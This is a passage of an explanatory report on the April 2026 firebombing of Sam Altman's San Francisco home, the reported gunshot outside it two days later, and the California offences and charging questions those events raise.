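# The reported gunshot outside Sam Altman's San Francisco home, 12 April 2026

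## What had happened at Altman's home two days earlier?

On Friday 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail (a bottle of flammable liquid with a lit fuse) at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston suburb of Spring, Texas, of throwing it. He has pleaded not guilty. Two days after the attack, early on Sunday 12 April, a passenger in a passing car appeared to fire a gun outside the same home.

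Days before the firebombing, The New Yorker had published an investigation that touched on some people's worries about Altman and his company, according to the Associated Press in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Fortune put the investigation at 16,000 words and noted that Altman had taken part in it.

### The firebombing and the arrest

The most detailed official account is an affidavit that Alexis Villalobos, an FBI special agent, swore on 13 April to obtain a federal arrest warrant. Such an affidavit has to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed an offence, and Villalobos left out facts that were not needed to show it. Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, called Altman "Victim-1" and OpenAI "Company-1", but the San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, named Altman as the target.

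According to Villalobos, at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama came to two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. He threw a lit incendiary device, which started a fire on top of one house's driveway gate, and fled. Surveillance cameras recorded the throw. Nobody reported an injury.

Other accounts put the attack a little earlier or later. The San Francisco District Attorney gave 3:30 a.m. in *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Altman gave 3:45 in a blog post, which the Free Press Journal quoted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home*, and the Associated Press gave about 4 a.m. The FBI's time is the most exact and probably the best one to use. Accounts also differ on where the bottle went. Altman wrote that it "bounced off the house", whereas Villalobos described only the fire on the gate. This matters because the defence has stressed how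 little the fire damaged.

Moreno-Gama next appeared at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, at around 5 a.m. (The Associated Press reported that he arrived less than an hour after the attack, which fits an attack at 4 a.m. but not one at 3:37.) Villalobos wrote that he struck the building's glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside; the affidavit paraphrases this statement rather than quoting it. Officers of the San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) arrested him there and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a blue lighter and a document. OpenAI confirmed the same day that police had arrested a man and that the attack had hurt no one (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*).

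Police kept Moreno-Gama in custody from then on, so he was not in the car outside Altman's home on Sunday 12 April. The Associated Press reported that he was in the San Francisco County Jail on Monday 13 April, and the local television station KTVU, in *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*, reported that a judge agreed on Tuesday to keep him there.

Altman responded to the firebombing on his blog within hours. He posted a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it might dissuade "the next person" from trying the same thing. He acknowledged that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, asked people to tone down their rhetoric, and complained about an "incendiary article", which Fortune took to be the New Yorker piece.

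### The document

The main evidence of a motive is the document that police took from Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters. Villalobos attributed it to him and described it as a three-part series.

The first part of the document was titled "Your Last Warning", followed by Moreno-Gama's name. According to the affidavit, the writer stated there that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". He also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. The second part, about "our impending extinction", described the danger he believed AI poses to humanity. The last part was a letter for Altman to read if he lived, in which the writer told him to take his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

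On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version of the text to people at his former college in Texas. This helps the prosecution because it ties the text to him independently of his backpack and suggests that he wanted others to read it. The phrase "killed /attempted to kill" suggests that the writer did not yet know how the attack would turn out.

His earlier messages on a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, were milder. He had joined the forum, on the chat platform Discord, about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI told reporters that he had no role in the group, and Discord has since banned him.

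### The charges

Jenkins announced the state charges on Monday 13 April. Eight of them concern the house: two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson, arson of a gate, and four counts for having or igniting the device, one of which alleges an intent to murder. Jenkins said the defendant tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the residence. Another three charges concern OpenAI's headquarters: attempted criminal threats, possession of a flammable substance and attempted arson of an occupied building. The charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison.

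Nearly a month later, Newsday (2026) reported that officials still had not said whether Altman was at home that night. A mistake about who was in the house would not by itself clear the defendant of the attempted murder counts, for which prosecutors have to prove that he meant to kill and took a direct step towards doing it.

The federal charges came the same Monday. One is attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison. The other is possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten years. The "firearm" in this count is a firebomb, because federal law on registered weapons defines "firearm" to include destructive devices, including incendiary ones. Villalobos did not allege that Moreno-Gama had a gun at either place, and nobody has alleged that he fired one.

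Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama owned a gun, and the District Attorney alleged that he brought one from Texas, along with a knife, ammunition and a list of targets. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised records that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained, which lend this some support. Moreno-Gama checked into a hotel near Union Square on 6 April, spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in the north of the state, and returned to the hotel on 9 April. On Sunday 12 April, two days after the firebombing and the same date as the reported gunshot, a housekeeper found a firearm in a room registered to him, and the hotel called the police. This gun is separate from the one reportedly fired outside Altman's home, as it was in the hotel room while its alleged owner was in jail. The records also showed that police were looking for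 a possible helper.

Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for the Northern District of California, said his office would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to his office's release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Some news reports did not make that condition clear. The Associated Press quoted his statement about domestic terrorism without the condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that he was already treating the attack that way. The complaint contains no separate count of terrorism.

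### The defence

Diamond Ward, the deputy public defender who represents Moreno-Gama, told reporters after his first court appearance on 14 April that he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and that prosecutors had overcharged him. "This case is a property crime at best," she said, pointing out that the attack had injured no one and had damaged a gate. She said that he was autistic and had a history of mental illness. His parents said in a statement that he was a caring person whom they had been trying to get into effective treatment, and that police had never arrested him before.

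Ward also accused the prosecutors of charging vandalism as attempted murder to win a billionaire's support. Jenkins replied that it would make no difference if the victim were "any average San Franciscan", because the evidence showed an intent to kill.

That is the real dispute, and Ward's argument about the defendant's illness is stronger than the one about the scorched gate. The gate is weak evidence of what the thrower intended, since a firebomb that does little damage may just have been badly thrown. But California lets a defendant use evidence of a mental disorder to dispute that he actually formed the intent a crime requires, and a jury that doubted the intent to kill could not convict him of attempted murder. Ward told reporters in May that the defendant's actions came from the crisis "and not any desire to harm", and that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers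 of AI. The forum messages fit that description, but the document, if he wrote it, does not, and the defence will have to explain it. Psychosis might be the explanation, though a psychotic person can still intend to kill.

### The case since April

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, after first appearing in federal court the previous Friday. The judge ordered a mental health evaluation at Ward's request.

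The two sides argued over bail the following week, as Courthouse News reported in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Ward asked Judge Kenneth Wine to release her client without bail or set bail at $10,000. She described him as a community college student with a pizzeria job and no criminal record, who had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and whose mother had moved to be near him. Prosecutor Heather Trevisan answered that the suspect had planned for weeks, renting a car, getting a gun and ammunition, driving to California and buying kerosene. She said he wanted to kill the people in the house, or to flush them out and kill them as they left. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward argued that the prosecution had no right to more until 30 days before trial.

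Wine kept Moreno-Gama in jail. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. He said that attacking a home with a firebomb was "extraordinary", however badly the attacker went about it.

The next step in the state case is a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The court first set it for 15 May. On 8 July, after Moreno-Gama agreed to a further delay, a judge set it for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court also heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant undergoes treatment and dismiss the charges if it succeeds. Maxwell wrote in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion,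 but by July Ward's office was not pursuing it "at this time". Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis during the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published report of what happened on 19 August, or of a trial date or change of plea in either court. There also appears to be no report of a ruling on his competency, which concerns whether he can now understand the proceedings and help his lawyers, not his state of mind in April. No conviction appears to have been reported, and the law presumes him innocent.

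## What do the police accounts say happened on 12 April?

San Francisco police wrote two known accounts of the reported gunshot. The more detailed one is an internal report that The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, obtained and described the same day. Other outlets then repeated the Standard's description. The only account police published is a short press release, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026).

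Only the initial police report ties the event to Altman. In the press release, police mentioned "a residence" in San Francisco's Russian Hill neighbourhood without saying whose it was. The two accounts clearly concern the same event, though, and OpenAI did not dispute the location when it told reporters that nothing suggested anyone had targeted Altman's home.

### From the first pass to the jail

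According to the Standard, a Honda sedan with two people in it passed Altman's property, came back a few minutes later and stopped at 1:40 a.m. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman's Home Allegedly Attacked for a Second Time* (2026) quotes the Standard as saying that the passenger then "put their hand out the window and appeared to fire a round". Guards at the property reported hearing a gunshot before the car sped away, and a surveillance camera caught its number plate, according to the summary in Fox News' *Two arrested possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026).

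The press release starts more than an hour later, at about 2:56 a.m., when officers responded to "a suspicious occurrence of possible shots fired". They learned that a vehicle with two occupants had driven past the residence at around the time of the possible shooting. The department's Special Investigation Division took over and found that the car belonged to a 25-year-old San Francisco woman. Police did not explain in the release how they traced it, but The Daily Wire's *AI-Related Violence Spikes, CEO Targeted* says they used the number plate.

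A specialist division probably took on the report of one possible shot, which hurt nobody, because its detectives were already investigating the firebombing of the same home. OpenAI had said that the police department's special investigations and arson units were leading that inquiry, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026).

Officers detained the woman and a 23-year-old man without incident at another address in the city. They searched the residence under a warrant and seized three firearms. Investigators "developed probable cause" to arrest the two, and police booked them into the county jail for negligent discharge, the offence of firing a gun in a grossly negligent manner.

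Police did not say when the detention, search or booking took place. But the San Francisco Police Department issued its press release at 4:30 that afternoon, so all three happened less than 14 hours after the first response.

The release puts the detention first, followed by the search, probable cause and the arrests. Detention and arrest are legally distinct, though several news reports treated them as one event. Police can detain somebody briefly on reasonable suspicion, which takes less evidence than the probable cause they need for an arrest. If the release gives the steps in the order they happened, something investigators found or heard after the detention may have given them grounds for the arrests. It could have been the guns or something the two told them, but police have not said.

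The search required a warrant, which a California judge can issue only if sworn evidence gives probable cause to expect relevant items at the place. The sworn statement for this warrant would probably be the best account of the evidence police had that day, but no news outlet appears to have published it.

### The 76 minutes

The car stopped at 1:40 a.m., according to the initial police report, and officers responded at about 2:56 a.m., according to the press release. The two times are consistent because the first is for the reported gunshot and the second is for the police response. But a gap of about 76 minutes is long for a suspected shooting outside a house that somebody had firebombed two days earlier, and the publicly known parts of the two accounts don't explain it.

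Some news reports gave only one of the two times, which obscures the gap between them. SFist's *Two Arrested in Shooting Near Sam Altman's Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) gave only the later time, "just before 3 am", so a reader would assume that the shot and the response came close together. The Daily Wire gave only the earlier one, reporting that guards alerted the authorities after hearing the gunshot at around 1:40, which is easy to read as an immediate call. The Standard, which The Daily Wire cited, gave no time for any call.

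The guards may have called late. A single bang at night could be a firework, so they may have checked the camera footage before deciding to report it. Or they may have called at once and the police may have been slow because nobody was hurt and the car had gone. Either delay would be somewhat surprising so soon after the firebombing, when the guards and the police were probably on edge.

A third possibility is that one of the times is wrong. California's clocks had gone forward an hour on 8 March, so a camera that nobody had reset would have shown 1:40 when the real time was 2:40. That would shrink the gap to 16 minutes. This is a guess that no source has suggested, but camera clocks are wrong often enough that 1:40 is not certain. The city's log of emergency calls would probably settle the question, as it should show when somebody first reported the noise, but no outlet appears to have reported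 what is in it.

The delay matters most for the physical evidence because, if 1:40 is right, cars and pedestrians could pass along the street outside the house for over an hour before officers came to look at it.

### One round or several

The initial police report describes one round, and the guards reported one gunshot. The press release used the plural, "possible shots fired", and news outlets either took it from there or used it out of headline habit. ABC News reported that the two "allegedly fired shots". The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) used both versions, with "shots were fired" in its summary and "a gun was discharged" in the article.

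The accounts better support a single round. The initial police report is more specific than the phrase "shots fired", and it agrees with what the guards heard. Police commonly use "shots fired" for any report of gunfire, so the officers who used it may not have meant that there was more than one shot.

The accounts also differ on how certain it is that there was a shot. In the initial police report, the passenger only "appeared" to fire. The press release is titled "Suspects involved in Shooting", but its text refers to "possible shots fired" and "the possible shooting". In that text, police wrote only that the car went past around the time of the possible shot, not that the shot came from it, though they must have believed someone in the car fired, since they booked the two for negligent discharge. SFist dropped the caution and reported that, according to investigators, a passenger "fired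 a single round".

### Whether the car stopped

According to the press release, the car "drove past a residence", but according to the initial police report, it drove past, returned and stopped. SFist followed the press release and reported that the two people fired a gun "while driving past".

The difference bears on how deliberate the act was. Somebody who fires from a moving car may hardly notice which house is alongside, whereas a driver who turns round and stops has at least chosen the spot. (The choice need not have anything to do with who lives there.)

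The initial police report is probably right about the stop. It gives a sequence of movements, as an officer would after watching camera footage or talking to someone who had. The later release covers the whole episode in one clause, and its author could easily have left out the stop as a detail. But detectives had taken over by the time of the release, and they may have corrected a first impression. The footage would show which account is true, but police published none with the release.

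Hoodline (2026), a local news site, made a further mistake about the location. It reported that officers had responded to possible gunfire on the block where they later detained the two. The police press release gives the location of the original call only as Russian Hill. The mistake is understandable because the two places are close together; SFist described the arrests as "nearby".

### The evidence that a gun went off

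No officer is known to have seen or heard the shot. Gizmodo noted that the initial police report drew on surveillance footage and Altman's security team. Each source could establish only part of what happened.

The camera footage and the guards' accounts together are fairly good evidence of a gunshot, though either would be weak alone, because a bang at the moment a passenger puts a hand out of a car window is hard to explain innocently. A camera can record a car, its plate, the time on the camera's clock and an arm coming out of a window. It may also catch a muzzle flash, though none of the coverage mentions one, but it would rarely show where a bullet went. The guards could report a bang and roughly where it came from, but people often mistake fireworks and backfiring engines for gunfire. It is not known whether the guards watched the footage before speaking to police, which might have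 influenced their accounts.

The police themselves connected the car with two people. The ownership record identifies the car's owner but not who was in it that night. Investigators evidently concluded that the woman and the man were the two occupants. They may have had good grounds, such as faces on the footage or statements from the two, but they have not made those grounds public. They also did not state in the release which of the two was in the passenger seat. Police booked both for negligent discharge, although the initial police report describes only one hand at the window.

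### The three firearms

Police have disclosed almost nothing about the seized guns, which look like the strongest physical evidence in the case. The press release gives their number, but not their type, calibre or owners, or whether any had recently been fired. Police also did not claim that one of the three was the gun from the car.

To make that link, examiners would normally need a bullet or a spent casing from the scene. A gun leaves fine marks on both, and an examiner can test-fire the seized weapon and compare the marks under a microscope. Whether there was a casing to find depends partly on the weapon. A semi-automatic pistol ejects a casing with each shot, and if it were held outside a car window, the casing would probably land in the road. A revolver keeps its casings until somebody empties it, so only the bullet would be left behind, and that could be very hard to find if the passenger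 had fired into the air.

The release lists negligent discharge as the only offence and does not suggest that police suspected the two of having the guns illegally. This is only weak evidence that they owned the guns lawfully, because checking a gun's history can take longer than an afternoon.

The gun from Moreno-Gama's hotel room is not one of the three.

### Whether anything was hit

None of the published accounts mentions a bullet mark, a recovered bullet, a casing or a ballistic match. None describes any damage to the house, and Fox News wrote that there were no reports of injuries.

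ABC News reported that Altman's residence "was struck by gunfire", and attributed this to police. Neither the press release nor the initial police report, as the Standard described it, includes this claim. ABC gave no supporting detail, such as a hole in a wall or a broken window. An officer could have told ABC privately, but more likely somebody at ABC took "shots fired" outside a house to mean shots that hit it.

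Police may have found something and withheld it, as investigators often do while a case is open. But a mark on the house would have been an important fact, and the guards were well placed to find one in daylight. On the public evidence, a passenger in the car probably fired one round outside Altman's home, and nobody has shown where the bullet went.

### What police have added since

Police have said very little about what happened on 12 April. Hoodline reported that Derrick Lew, the police chief, posted on X the same day to thank the officers for getting "dangerous weapons off our streets". The post shortened his quotation from the press release and added no facts about the shot. Gizmodo wrote that the department did not respond to questions on Monday 13 April. When The Daily Wire asked, police answered with a sentence from the press release, that the investigation was still "open and active"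 despite the arrests.

A copy of the page on the San Francisco Police Department's website, displayed beside announcements dated 20 November 2026, has the same text as in April. It still describes the investigation as open, though that may only mean that nobody has edited the page. The department seems to publish some follow-ups under the original number with a letter added. For example, one of the November announcements, about an arrest over a fatal traffic collision, is numbered 26-114(a). No such follow-up to number 26-044 has been found.

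## What were the two booked for, and were they prosecuted?

Police booked the woman and the man for a single offence, negligent discharge of a firearm, under section 246.3 of the California Penal Code. Despite its name, the offence covers only deliberate shots, so a person whose gun goes off by accident has not committed it, however careless they were. No published report has surfaced of a charge against either of them, or of a dismissal or conviction.

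### What "negligent discharge" means

The California Penal Code's *Section 246.3* (2024) defines the crime as willfully firing a gun "in a grossly negligent manner which could result in injury or death". The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 970. Shooting Firearm or BB Device in Grossly Negligent Manner* (2025), the standard text judges use to explain the crime to juries, lists what a prosecutor has to prove.

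First, the defendant must have meant to fire. The negligence in section 246.3 lies in choosing to shoot at such a time and place, whereas gun owners often use "negligent discharge" to mean setting off a gun by mistake through careless handling. A jury could not convict the passenger in the Honda if the gun had gone off unexpectedly while the passenger was showing it off. Nor could it convict somebody who pulled the trigger believing that the gun was empty. The notes to the instruction quote a 2004 ruling by the state's Supreme Court that such a person "would not be guilty".

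The defendant must also have fired with gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. It means acting so recklessly as to create a high risk of death or serious injury, when a reasonable person would have known of that risk. Finally, the shot must have been capable of injuring or killing someone.

A shot into the air can meet all of these conditions. California passed the law in 1988 mainly to stop people firing into the sky at New Year and on the Fourth of July. According to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ramirez* (2009), the first version would have made any deliberate shot in a city a felony. Critics objected that an early draft could make felons of people who shot at tin cans or rabbits from the road, and after several amendments legislators settled on the present language about risk. The first appeal under the new law, in 1993, concerned a man who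 had fired into the air in a busy parking lot. He argued that shooting straight up was not grossly negligent, but the court disagreed because the bullet might have hit somebody and the shot might have led somebody else to fire back.

In Ramirez, the court held that it is enough that people were likely to be in the area. It rejected the state Attorney General's argument that the offence requires an actual person in harm's way. Nobody knows where a bullet fired into the air will land, so if prosecutors had to identify the person it endangered, they would lose most of the cases the law was meant for.

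Section 246.3 therefore fits the reported gunshot fairly easily. Russian Hill is a crowded residential neighbourhood, and guards were close enough to hear the bang. If the passenger deliberately fired a live round there, it would hardly matter which way the gun pointed. A hand going out of the window just before the bang is also good evidence that the shot was deliberate. It would be harder to prove that the round was live without a bullet, and a blank fired out of a car window would probably not count as a shot that could have injured or killed somebody.

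Prosecutors can charge the offence as a misdemeanor or a felony. A misdemeanor carries up to a year in county jail. A felony carries 16 months, two years or three years, according to the defence firm David P. Shapiro Law, and the defendant normally serves that in county jail too. Police did not say in the press release whether they had booked the two for a misdemeanor or a felony.

### Shooting at a house

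Shooting at an inhabited dwelling is the obvious candidate among the more serious offences. California Penal Code section 246 makes it a felony in every case, punishable by three, five or seven years in state prison, or by six months to a year in county jail.

The shooter must act willfully and maliciously. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 965. Shooting at Inhabited House or Occupied Motor Vehicle* (2025) defines acting maliciously as intentionally doing something wrongful, or meaning to disturb, annoy or injure somebody. Hatred isn't required. A house counts as inhabited if somebody uses it as a home, even when nobody is in. So it would not matter whether Altman was at home on 12 April, or whether the passenger knew whose house it was.

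The difficult part is the meaning of "at", which was the deciding issue in a 2005 appeal with quite similar facts. A foreman at a company in Banning, in southern California, argued with a colleague over the wall of the company's yard. The colleague told police that the foreman then stopped his car in the street, pointed a rifle and fired about six times through the open passenger window. An officer searched the property and found no bullet holes, but there were two casings in the road outside. The jury acquitted the foreman of attempted murder but convicted him of assault with a firearm and of shooting at an occupied building. During deliberations, the jurors had asked whether the building had to be the actual target.

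*People v. Overman* (King, 2005) held that section 246 does not require the shooter to fire directly at a building. It is also an offence to fire so close to one that the shooter shows conscious indifference to the likelihood of hitting it, or people in or around it. But King, writing for the appeal court, overturned the conviction because the jurors might have settled on negligent discharge, and the trial judge should have given them that choice. No witness said they had seen where the rifle was pointing when it went off, and no bullet had visibly hit anything. The defence said that the defendant had fired into the air, and that he was such a good shot that he would have hit anything he aimed at.

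The published evidence for section 246 is thinner in the Altman case than in Banning. The accounts describe one round, no earlier quarrel and no witness who saw a gun pointed at anybody. The argument about marksmanship does not apply here, however, because nothing is known about how well the passenger could shoot. In a dense street, a level shot towards the houses from a car stopped outside them would very likely be close enough to count, but a shot into the air might well not be. The choice between the two offences could therefore depend on the angle of the passenger's arm, which the surveillance footage may or may not show.

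Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* (2026), citing another outlet's account of the initial police report, reported that the passenger appeared to fire a round "at" one side of Altman's property. If the officer meant the direction of the shot, this is the best public evidence for the more serious offence. But the officer may only have meant that the car was on that side of the property. King quoted an older ruling that called "at" "a word of great relativity and elasticity of meaning", and a paraphrase this far removed from the police report is a poor basis for choosing between its meanings.

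Anyone who shoots at an inhabited house also commits a negligent discharge, as all seven justices of the Supreme Court of California agreed in Ramirez. In that case, a man fired repeatedly from an apartment during an armed standoff and hit three neighbouring ones. The trial court convicted him of ten negligent discharges and three shootings at an inhabited dwelling, and three of the shots led to convictions for both offences. The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to reverse three of the negligent discharge counts, because one shot cannot support convictions for both an offence and a lesser offence included in it. Booking the two people arrested on 12 April under section 246.3 therefore did not rule out a charge under section 246. Prosecutors would have needed evidence of one further fact, that the house was in the line of fire or close to it.

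### Shooting from a car

Police did not book the two for shooting from a motor vehicle, which may be the offence that best fits the reported facts. The California Penal Code's *Section 26100* (2024) makes it a crime to willfully and maliciously fire a gun from a motor vehicle, punishable by up to a year in county jail or a term in state prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the shot had a target or endangered anybody. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 968. Shooting From Motor Vehicle* (2025) uses much the same broad definition of malice as the instruction on shooting at a house, and firing a gun out of a car at night to frighten or annoy the neighbours would meet it.

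A more serious version of the offense, firing at a person who is not in a vehicle, carries three, five or seven years in state prison. Prosecutors would have to show that the passenger fired at a guard or somebody else in the street. No published account mentions anybody in the line of fire.

Under Section 26100, a driver who knowingly permits somebody else to shoot from the vehicle also faces up to a year in jail, or 16 months, two years or three years in state prison. So does the vehicle's owner, even one who is not in it at the time, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 969. Permitting Someone to Shoot From Vehicle* (2025). Police have not said whether the woman, who owns the Honda, was driving it. If police were right that these two were the occupants, it may not matter much which seat each was in, because the case against one would depend on whether they fired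 maliciously, and the case against the other on whether they knowingly allowed it.

The main difficulty would be proving what the driver knew. Drivers and owners have a legal duty to act, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *People v. Tucker* (2019) when discussing an earlier challenge to the law, but only if they know what they are permitting. A driver whose passenger suddenly pulls out a gun and fires once has had no chance to permit or forbid anything. The two police accounts differ on whether the car stopped outside the house. This could matter in court, because a stop just before the shot would suggest that the driver knew what was coming.

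Convicting the driver would be harder under section 246.3, because that section applies only to the person who fires. Prosecutors could convict a driver only as an accomplice, by proving that he or she knew what the passenger intended and meant to help. Merely allowing the shot would not be enough. Police still booked both people under this section, either because investigators thought the one who did not fire had helped the other, or because they did not yet know which of them had fired.

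### Attempted murder

The police allegations fall well short of attempted murder. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 600. Attempted Murder* (2025), that charge requires intent to kill. Recklessness is not enough, even if it would make the shooter guilty of murder if the bullet killed someone.

A single shot from a car can, however, support a conviction for attempted murder. In July 2005 a man in Los Angeles fired one round from a slowly moving car at seven police officers and a civilian standing about 60 feet away in a dark parking lot. Witnesses said that he had taken them for members of a rival gang. The bullet nearly cut off an officer's finger. A jury convicted him of eight attempted murders, one for each person in the group. In *People v. Perez* (2010), the Supreme Court of California upheld only one of these convictions, because the evidence showed that he meant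 to kill somebody in the group but not all of them. The court wrote that endangering people's lives does not by itself establish an intent to kill, but it accepted that jurors may infer that intent when a person fires towards somebody at fairly close range in a way that could have been fatal.

Shooting at a house can also lead to a conviction for attempted murder. *People v. Felix* (O'Neill, 2009) describes a man who threatened to kill another man, then fired twice into the victim's main bedroom window, knowing he was at home. The jury convicted the shooter of attempted premeditated murder. The threat, the choice of window and his knowledge that the victim was inside were evidence of an intent to kill that two bullet holes alone might not have proved.

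A charge of attempted murder does not require that anyone was hurt. Moreno-Gama faces two such counts although the firebombing injured nobody, but prosecutors in his case have a document as evidence of intent. No published account of the reported gunshot describes comparable evidence, or says that the passenger fired at the guards, made a threat or targeted a window.

If evidence of an intent to kill did emerge, the driver could also face a charge of attempted murder. In one California case, two men exchanged words at a convenience store with a third, who was with his girlfriend and her two young children. The driver later stopped near the family as they walked along the pavement, and his companion got out and shot at them several times. Both men were convicted of premeditated attempted murder. The driver was sentenced to seven years to life plus ten years, and the gunman to seven years to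 life plus almost 50 years.

### What the choice of offence suggests

Police booked the two within hours, based on what they knew by Sunday afternoon. If they applied section 246.3 as written, they believed somebody had fired on purpose. That belief would rule out one innocent explanation, that a gun went off by accident in a passing car.

The booking may also mean that the detectives had no evidence they trusted about where the gun was pointing. They were probably already working on the firebombing, so with clear footage of a gun aimed at the house, they would very likely have booked the two for shooting at an inhabited dwelling.

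This inference is weaker than it looks, though, because police also left out shooting from a vehicle, which they could have supported with much the same evidence. They were evidently not listing every offence that might fit. They may have picked one that was easy to justify and would keep the two in jail while detectives continued investigating. They had also had little time to examine the three seized guns or look for a bullet in daylight.

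The booking is modest evidence that police could not show that day that anyone had shot at the house. It is not evidence that the passenger fired into the air, and it doesn't indicate why the car was there.

### From booking to charge

Police can book a person on their own authority, but a prosecutor has to file a formal complaint in court to charge them. In San Francisco, that decision belongs to the District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins. The police chief, Derrick Lew, promised in the San Francisco Police Department release that people who do such things would be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law", but his department could not deliver that alone.

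The charging decision has to come quickly if the person is still in jail. The California Penal Code's *California § 849* (2026) covers arrests without a warrant. These arrests were probably of that kind, since police mentioned a warrant only for the search. Unless the person is released, police must bring them before a magistrate without unnecessary delay, and the magistrate must receive a complaint stating the charge. Section 825 sets a limit of 48 hours after the arrest, not counting Sundays and holidays, according to the text FindLaw (2026) listed as current in January. If the time runs out while the court is closed, the California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 825* extends it to the next court session.

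Since police arrested the two on a Sunday, the 48 hours would in effect have run from midnight that night to the end of Tuesday 14 April. On a plain reading, prosecutors then had until the court session of Wednesday 15 April. But this deadline applies only to people in custody. If either had posted bail or left jail with a notice to appear, the first court date could have been weeks later. The deadline also covers only the first appearance. At Moreno-Gama's first appearance, the judge postponed his arraignment for three weeks at his lawyers' request, Bloomberg Government reported.

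Prosecutors also apply a stricter test than police do. An officer needs only probable cause. Prosecutors generally file a charge only if they think that they can prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. (In principle the courts would let a case begin on less, but professional standards discourage it, and so does the prospect of losing.)

A San Francisco murder case from the same spring shows that a person can be booked and then not charged. Police watched a man for four days over a killing on 24 March 2026, got an arrest warrant from a judge and booked him for murder. Mission Local reported that Jenkins's office declined to charge him because it could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had not acted in self-defence. The jail released him about a day and a half after his arrest. A police source told the outlet that such refusals are uncommon once there is a warrant. The office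 said it would look at the case again if more evidence came in.

The reported gunshot would pose a different difficulty because there were two suspects and apparently only one of them fired. Police can have reasonable grounds to suspect both, but a jury cannot convict both of firing a gun just because one of them must have done it. Unless the footage, a statement or physical evidence identified the passenger, a prosecutor might have been confident that a crime had taken place but unable to prove who committed it.

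Several news outlets treated the booking as a charge. Fox News (2026) attributed to the police a statement that the two "were arrested and charged with negligent discharge", although police had written only that they were booked. Engadget also reported that they "were charged", and in the same article wrongly said that Moreno-Gama was charged with murder instead of attempted murder. The Next Web combined the two terms in the phrase "booked on charges of negligent discharge".

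The mistake is easy to make, because Americans commonly call the offences on a jail's booking sheet "charges". It was probably easier still that week, because Jenkins charged someone else over an attack on the same home, as Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported. The mistake matters because "charged" implies that a prosecutor had reviewed the evidence against two private people and thought it good enough for a trial, and there is no public sign that any prosecutor had done so when these articles appeared.

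### The outcome

Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no report that prosecutors charged either the woman or the man, or declined to, or that a court dismissed a case or convicted anyone. The San Francisco Superior Court's records would be much more reliable than news coverage, but no outlet appears to have reported their contents.

The silence does not show whether there was a case, and the evidence either way is weak. Jenkins's office does publicise some prosecutions involving guns. The San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED WITH MURDER, ASSAULT, ARSON, AND MULTIPLE FIREARM CHARGES* (2026), for example, announced charges against a 68-year-old man over a fatal shooting in the Outer Sunset district. But that was a killing, and an office could easily file a misdemeanor over a single shot that hit nobody without telling the press. On the other hand, reporters were following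 events at Altman's home closely that April and might have been expected to notice if the two had appeared in court.

Prosecutors could still charge somebody with negligent discharge over this shot until April 2029, because California generally allows three years to bring a case for an offence that can be a felony. If the arrests never lead to a conviction, the two can ask a court to seal their arrest records, and anyone looking for the outcome after that might find nothing official.

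## Was the shot aimed at Altman or connected with the firebombing?

No published evidence shows that the passenger aimed at Altman's home, that either person in the car knew whose home it was, or that either had any link to Moreno-Gama, who is accused of the firebombing. These are separate questions. Someone could fire at the house without knowing whose it was, or know and fire into the air. An imitator who had read about the firebombing could also shoot at the house deliberately without having had any contact with Moreno-Gama.

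The two public statements on the subject make different claims. Officials said they had no evidence of a link to Moreno-Gama, while OpenAI said the event had nothing to do with Altman. The officials could be right and OpenAI wrong, because someone with no link to Moreno-Gama could still have targeted Altman.

### Whether the passenger aimed at the property

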